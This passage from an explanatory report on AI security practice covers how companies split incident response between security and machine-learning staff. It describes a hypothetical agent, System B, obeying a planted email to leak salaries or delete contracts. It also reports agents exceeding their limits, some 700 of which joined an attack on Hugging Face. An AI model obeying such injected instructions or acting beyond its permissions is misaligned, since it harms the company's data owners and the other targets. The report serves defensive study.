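The distinction can be difficult to draw because it may depend only on the sender's purpose. Suppose a supplier emails an employee, "Please delete our old contracts", and System B reads the message and deletes them. This could be a control incident, because the supplier is not an adversary and the company did not order the deletion. If a criminal sent the same sentence to cause damage, it would not be a control incident, even though the words and the lost files would be identical.

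Separating incidents with an attacker from those without one is still useful in the final record, because a count of control incidents helps the company judge how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. If that count included incidents caused by planted instructions, a rise in attacks would look like a deterioration in the agents. To avoid this, the company can leave the cause open at first, respond to the harm, and record the category when it has evidence.

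### How far an agent resembles an insider

Security teams already deal with incidents whose source has legitimate access. An *insider threat* is the risk that an employee or contractor will use such access to cause harm, on purpose or by accident. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a forecast by Craig Porter, a Gartner analyst, that internal policy breaches will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. His figure includes both people sharing too much information and AI behaving wrongly, so it doesn't show how often the AI is at fault.

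The comparison with a human insider works well for access. A payroll clerk may open the salary table but may not send it to a friend. Similarly, System B may be able to use a tool in ways that are not part of its task. Eurasia Review describes a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* describes advice to control and track access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm. A company can follow this advice without knowing why System B did something.

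Other parts of the guide don't apply to System B. CISA wants organisations to work with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, and to assess the risk that each individual poses. System B has no career to lose or grievance for a manager to settle. Unlike an employee's record, System B's good record may also mean little after the provider replaces the model, because it describes a different model.

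Agents that run on the same model share its weights, so a failure in one is a reason to examine the others, as the October practices recommend. With human employees the inference is weaker, since one dishonest clerk is weak evidence that her colleagues are dishonest. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even in that case, the agents resembled insiders only in relation to OpenAI, which had given them their access, and were outsiders to Hugging Face.

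The comparison also does not fit every failure of System B. When the system obeys the salary email, it resembles an honest employee tricked by a stranger, and the company should look for the stranger. A wrong notice period resembles an ordinary mistake at work, which a company would seldom refer to its insider-threat team.

The comparison could also lead investigators to the wrong person. System B sends mail from an employee's account, so the log of the leaked salaries may contain only her name. Nelson and colleagues advise telling human resources when a malicious insider has acted, and a team that relied on this log might report her. The BeyondTrust article recommends that organisations be able to distinguish a user's actions from an agent's actions in her name. The company needs to set up logging that does this before an incident, because the difference may be impossible to reconstruct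 afterwards.

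## Dividing the work between security and machine-learning staff

Setting up a log that separates an employee's actions from System B's requires the company's security analysts, who know what investigators will need, and its machine-learning engineers, who know where the tool calls happen. The engineers retrain System A and maintain the program around System B's model. If each group assumes that the other has set up the log, there won't be one. Surveys and interviews since 2020 suggest that gaps like this are common.

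### What practitioners knew in 2020

The two earliest studies are now mainly of historical interest because both took place well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and published the results as *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

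Many of the security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure against manipulation because large companies such as Google and Facebook had published them. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with the problem. A company that rents System B's model could easily make the same assumption.

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 machine-learning practitioners between July and October 2020. About 65% called the security of their models important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of four common attacks, even with a short explanation of each. Knowledge of security barely correlated with considering it important (0.07). It correlated more strongly with years of experience (0.36), and the level of academic education made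 no measurable difference. The participants were unpaid volunteers who were probably more interested in security than most of their colleagues, so general awareness may have been lower.

### Whether later studies agree

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. When describing their most pressing security problems, the practitioners mentioned ordinary ones such as access control 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

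Twenty-four of the participants said somebody or something had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning. The rest described data breaches, ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, or incidents too vague to classify. Three of the five were evasion cases, and two of those involved errors by self-driving vehicles that may not have been caused deliberately. In one of the two poisoning cases, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Neither team would easily catch this alone, because the security team would see authorised people doing their jobs and the engineers would see a model that had become less accurate.

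Bieringer, Grosse and others had earlier interviewed 15 practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). Nearly half of those who described their background had one in security, yet participants often did not distinguish threats to models from ordinary security threats. Some thought defending models was someone else's job. Because the two studies share several researchers, they are not fully independent.

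For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why machine-learning models often go undefended. Almost none had tested their models against attackers before release, and none monitored them for attacks. Companies often hadn't made clear who was responsible for defending a model, and security and machine-learning teams worked in isolation. Several participants believed the two fields had nothing to do with each other. Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing website, so permanent staff at large companies may have different experiences.

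The newest publication, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), includes a survey of 12 professionals. The researchers recruited some of them at a conference in March 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects.

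Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models, but their own table doesn't support this. They asked how relevant security is to machine learning:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security education (7 people)** | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| **No security education (5 people)** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The people with a security education chose the strongest answer less often. The reported figure of 0.035, which would normally count as statistically significant, is the probability of getting exactly this table by chance. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, it is

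C(4, 1) × C(7, 6) × C(1, 0) / C(12, 7) = 28 / 792 ≈ 0.035

Fisher's exact test, which they used, also includes every other table that is at least as unlikely. This gives a p-value of 57 / 792, or about 0.07. For privacy education, Kakkad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001, but the correct value is about 0.73. Grosse and colleagues have better evidence for a similar claim. In their much larger sample, people who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks.

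The shortage of tools and knowledge that Kumar and colleagues described therefore lasted at least a few years. It is much less clear how far the shortage has eased since companies began using assistants like System B, because the larger surveys were done before then.

### Words with two meanings

Some misunderstandings begin with vocabulary. The meanings below overlap, and not everyone in either field uses the words this way:

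| Word | What a security analyst may mean | What a machine-learning engineer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Resists someone who is trying to break it | Stays accurate on noisy or unfamiliar data |
| Attack | A hostile act | Any input designed to fool a model, even in a laboratory |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Also the secrecy of training data and weights |
| Red team | Independent specialists who try to break into an organisation by any route | People who try to get forbidden output from a model |

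An engineer may test System A on randomly blurred screenshots and report that it is robust. A security analyst may then remove evasion from the list of risks, although a phisher's carefully chosen changes could still fool the model. Similarly, a manager who wants to know whether a stranger could access the payroll may pay for a "red team" and receive a list of offensive sentences that System B produced.

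The term "attack" is difficult to apply even when people agree on its definition. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that people who wear sunglasses make face recognition harder whether or not they mean to. Their report came out of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme.

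The workshop also discussed the difference between *remediating* a flaw (removing it or taking the system out of service) and *mitigating* it (making its exploitation rarer or less harmful). Security professionals distinguish the two, but according to Musser and colleagues, machine-learning engineers generally don't. An engineer who puts a filter in front of System B might report that she has fixed the salary email flaw. The analyst then closes the case, even though the model will still follow instructions in any version of the email that gets past the filter.

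This confusion also affects arguments about disclosure. One participant thought that flaws without a patch called for more secrecy, because publication would help attackers. Another wanted users to know about such flaws so they could protect themselves, and argued that secrecy is mainly useful while a vendor prepares a patch. The workshop left the question open, and a company can't settle it until its staff agree on what counts as a patch.

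### Different standards of proof and different rewards

If a penetration tester gets System B to send out the salary table once, an engineer used to averages may dismiss the result because System B handled 99.9% of the test emails correctly. The tester can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a defence because it failed once, even if it lowered the attack's success rate from 10% to 0.1%.

Test reports should include the working email as well as the success rate. The two teams should agree before the test on what result would stop the release.

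The groups also have different incentives. Academics typically try to beat a benchmark on a fixed dataset, as Boenisch and colleagues describe, while professionals in industry have a performance target and can change the data or model to reach it. Musser and colleagues write that academics, companies and government researchers all have incentives to treat small gains in summary performance scores as the main sign of progress. They cite estimates that less than 1% of academic AI research deals with adversarial machine learning. A security team's success is harder to measure because it means that no incident occurs.

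One workshop participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. This gives an engineer with a deadline a reason to postpone the defences. Several participants added that flaws in AI attract unusual attention, which gives organisations a reason not to disclose them and perhaps not to look for them.

### What the CSET workshop recommended

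The workshop took place in July 2022. CSET lists participants from industry, universities, law and government, most of whom supported the 11 recommendations in the report of April 2023. The recommendations are expert judgement, and some have had more effect than others:

| Recommendation | Developments since the workshop |
|---|---|
| Manage security risks throughout an AI system's life | NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its AI cybersecurity profile and control overlays are unfinished |
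| Try extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI flaws | The CVE Program numbers some AI flaws, and CWE has entries for them |
| Consult specialists in bias and robustness | Microsoft's AI red team looks for security flaws and other harms |
| Share information about attacks | Sixteen companies contributed to one expansion of ATLAS |
| Build security into every stage of development | Unclear, since the larger surveys are older than the recommendation |
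| Tell people when a high-risk system affects them, and disclose important trade-offs | The G7 guidance on AI bills of materials helps buyers more than the people affected |
| US agencies should explain how AI security fits their rules | NIST, CISA and the NSA have published voluntary guidance |
| Leave anti-hacking laws as they are for now | Required no action |
| Researchers and security practitioners should collaborate more | Staff from a university, a company and two government institutes joined NIST in writing its taxonomy |
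| Fund AI security research and free tools | The US government's TrojAI programme funded work on backdoors, but started before the workshop |
| Governments should offer test beds and audits | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test agents |

The workshop didn't necessarily cause any of these developments. NIST was already working on its framework, and some of the report's co-authors worked for organisations that later acted, such as MITRE and CISA.

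The participants didn't think AI flaws differed enough from other flaws to need a separate set of processes. But Musser and colleagues warn in their report against giving the work to an existing security team without extra training and resources, because assessing these flaws takes skills that security practitioners don't usually have.

### Whether working together helps

The clearest figures on pairing security experts with developers come from ordinary software. After a computer worm hit its products in 2001, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired the two groups to fix known bugs. This led to its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for each stage of development. Kumar and colleagues report that reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. These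 are Microsoft's figures about its own products, which also changed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the pairing.

Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates, but fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to one. Boenisch and colleagues cite studies in which computer-science students used significantly more security measures only when explicitly asked to. Knowing about security did not guarantee that the students wrote secure software. The company should therefore put security requirements in its engineers' written tasks rather than assume that a training course will be enough.

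In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. In one AI application, the team found a flaw in an outdated video-processing component that a tester who only wrote prompts would have missed. The team uses automation to cover more ground, but still wants people, including specialists in subjects such as medicine, to judge the results.

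This supports mixed teams, but Microsoft did not compare them with separate ones. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar co-wrote the 2020 interview study, the CSET report and the lessons, so this does not independently confirm the earlier work.

Joint exercises can also bring the two groups together. In June 2024, CISA held a *tabletop exercise*, in which participants talk through an invented incident, with more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry. The company could run a similar exercise in an afternoon using the salary email. Staff would probably discover missing contacts or logs before they need them, though this benefit is plausible but has not been measured.

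Kakkad and colleagues tested a more technical exercise, a *capture-the-flag* contest, in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden code. Fifteen students had 15 minutes for each of two puzzles. In the first, they typed sentences to train a model until it was at least 80% confident about six test cases, and 12 of them succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that the chatbot would mistake one cookie for another product, and none of them succeeded.

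In the student contest, nobody solved the only puzzle that required an attack. After the contest, more students than before rejected the idea that machine learning and security were unrelated, but their opinions are weak evidence of what they learned. Ten of the 15 students specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the result also provides little evidence about training machine-learning engineers. A company that tries such a contest should probably allow more time and include both security and machine-learning staff in each group.

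### Writing down and sharing security facts

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and limits, and a *datasheet* does the same for a dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the research on both and finds that these documents seldom cover security. In one study Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases.

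Appel's proposal to add a security section to these documents is sensible, but people may leave it as empty as the old sections. In a survey about ordinary software documentation, developers mostly blamed such gaps on a lack of time. The company could require the section before release and keep it short. For System B, it could list the model version, the tools and their permissions, the test results, the attacks that still work and the person to call.

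Security staff also need information from outside the company. Musser and colleagues found few trusted channels through which organisations could report attacks on their AI systems to each other. In September 2022, ATLAS had 15 case studies, which they considered a severe undercount because organisations feared publicity. By September 2025 it had 33, but public case studies can't include details that a victim will share only in confidence.

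Banks and hospitals already exchange confidential warnings through *information sharing and analysis centres*. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025, and Palo Alto Networks later did the same. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. A mid-sized company may get help sooner from System B's provider.

### Who does what for System B

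In the table, "engineers" means the machine-learning engineers, and the "owner" is the manager responsible for what System B does. A data owner is someone like the payroll manager.

| Task | Leads | Must consult | What they hand over | Sign that the handover has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Security | Engineers | List of models, mailboxes, folders and tools | An incident involves a folder that isn't on the list |
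| Objectives | Owner | Security, data owners, lawyers | Written limits, such as "no payroll data leaves the company" | Testers have to guess what counts as a failure |
| Threat model | Security | Engineers | Likely attackers and their routes | Engineers defend only against attacks from research papers |
| Choice of model | Engineers | Security, purchasing | Model version, documentation and contract | Nobody knows which version ran last week |
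| Access rights | Security | Engineers, data owners | Minimum rights for each tool | System B has a right that no task requires |
| Safeguards | Engineers | Security | Working limits, filters and logs | Security first sees the design on release day |
| Attack tests | Security | Engineers | Working attacks, attempts and success rates | The report has an average but no example |
| Release | Owner | Security, engineers | Signed decision with the remaining risks | Each team thinks the other approved it |
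| Model updates | Engineers | Security, provider | Notice of the change and new test results | Security learns of the change from a complaint |
| Monitoring | Security | Engineers | Examples of normal and suspicious tool calls | Analysts close alerts they don't understand |
| Flaw reports | Security | Engineers, provider | The attack, dates and version | The provider can't repeat the test |
| Incident response | Security | Engineers, data owners, lawyers | Original prompt, output and tool calls | The log contains only an employee's name |
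| Incident review | Owner | Everyone involved | Changes, each with a name and deadline | The same attack works after the next update |

The evidence is strongest for naming one leader per task, because Mink and colleagues found unclear responsibility and isolated teams. They also found that practitioners rarely tested models against attackers and never monitored them for attacks, so those tasks have their own rows. The student studies support explicit written requests. The choice of leader in each row is a judgement, since none of these studies compared companies that divided the work differently. Security leads the attack tests because the people who built the safeguards are poorly placed to judge them, but a company whose engineers know more about attacks than its security staff could have the engineers manage outside testers.

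In a small company, one person may have to do both jobs. The handovers still matter, because whoever covers for that person during a holiday will need the list of folders and the model version. The company can check the table by going through the case of the forty deleted contracts and asking each person what they would have received, and from whom. If two people name each other as the source of the tool log, the company needs to decide who supplies it.
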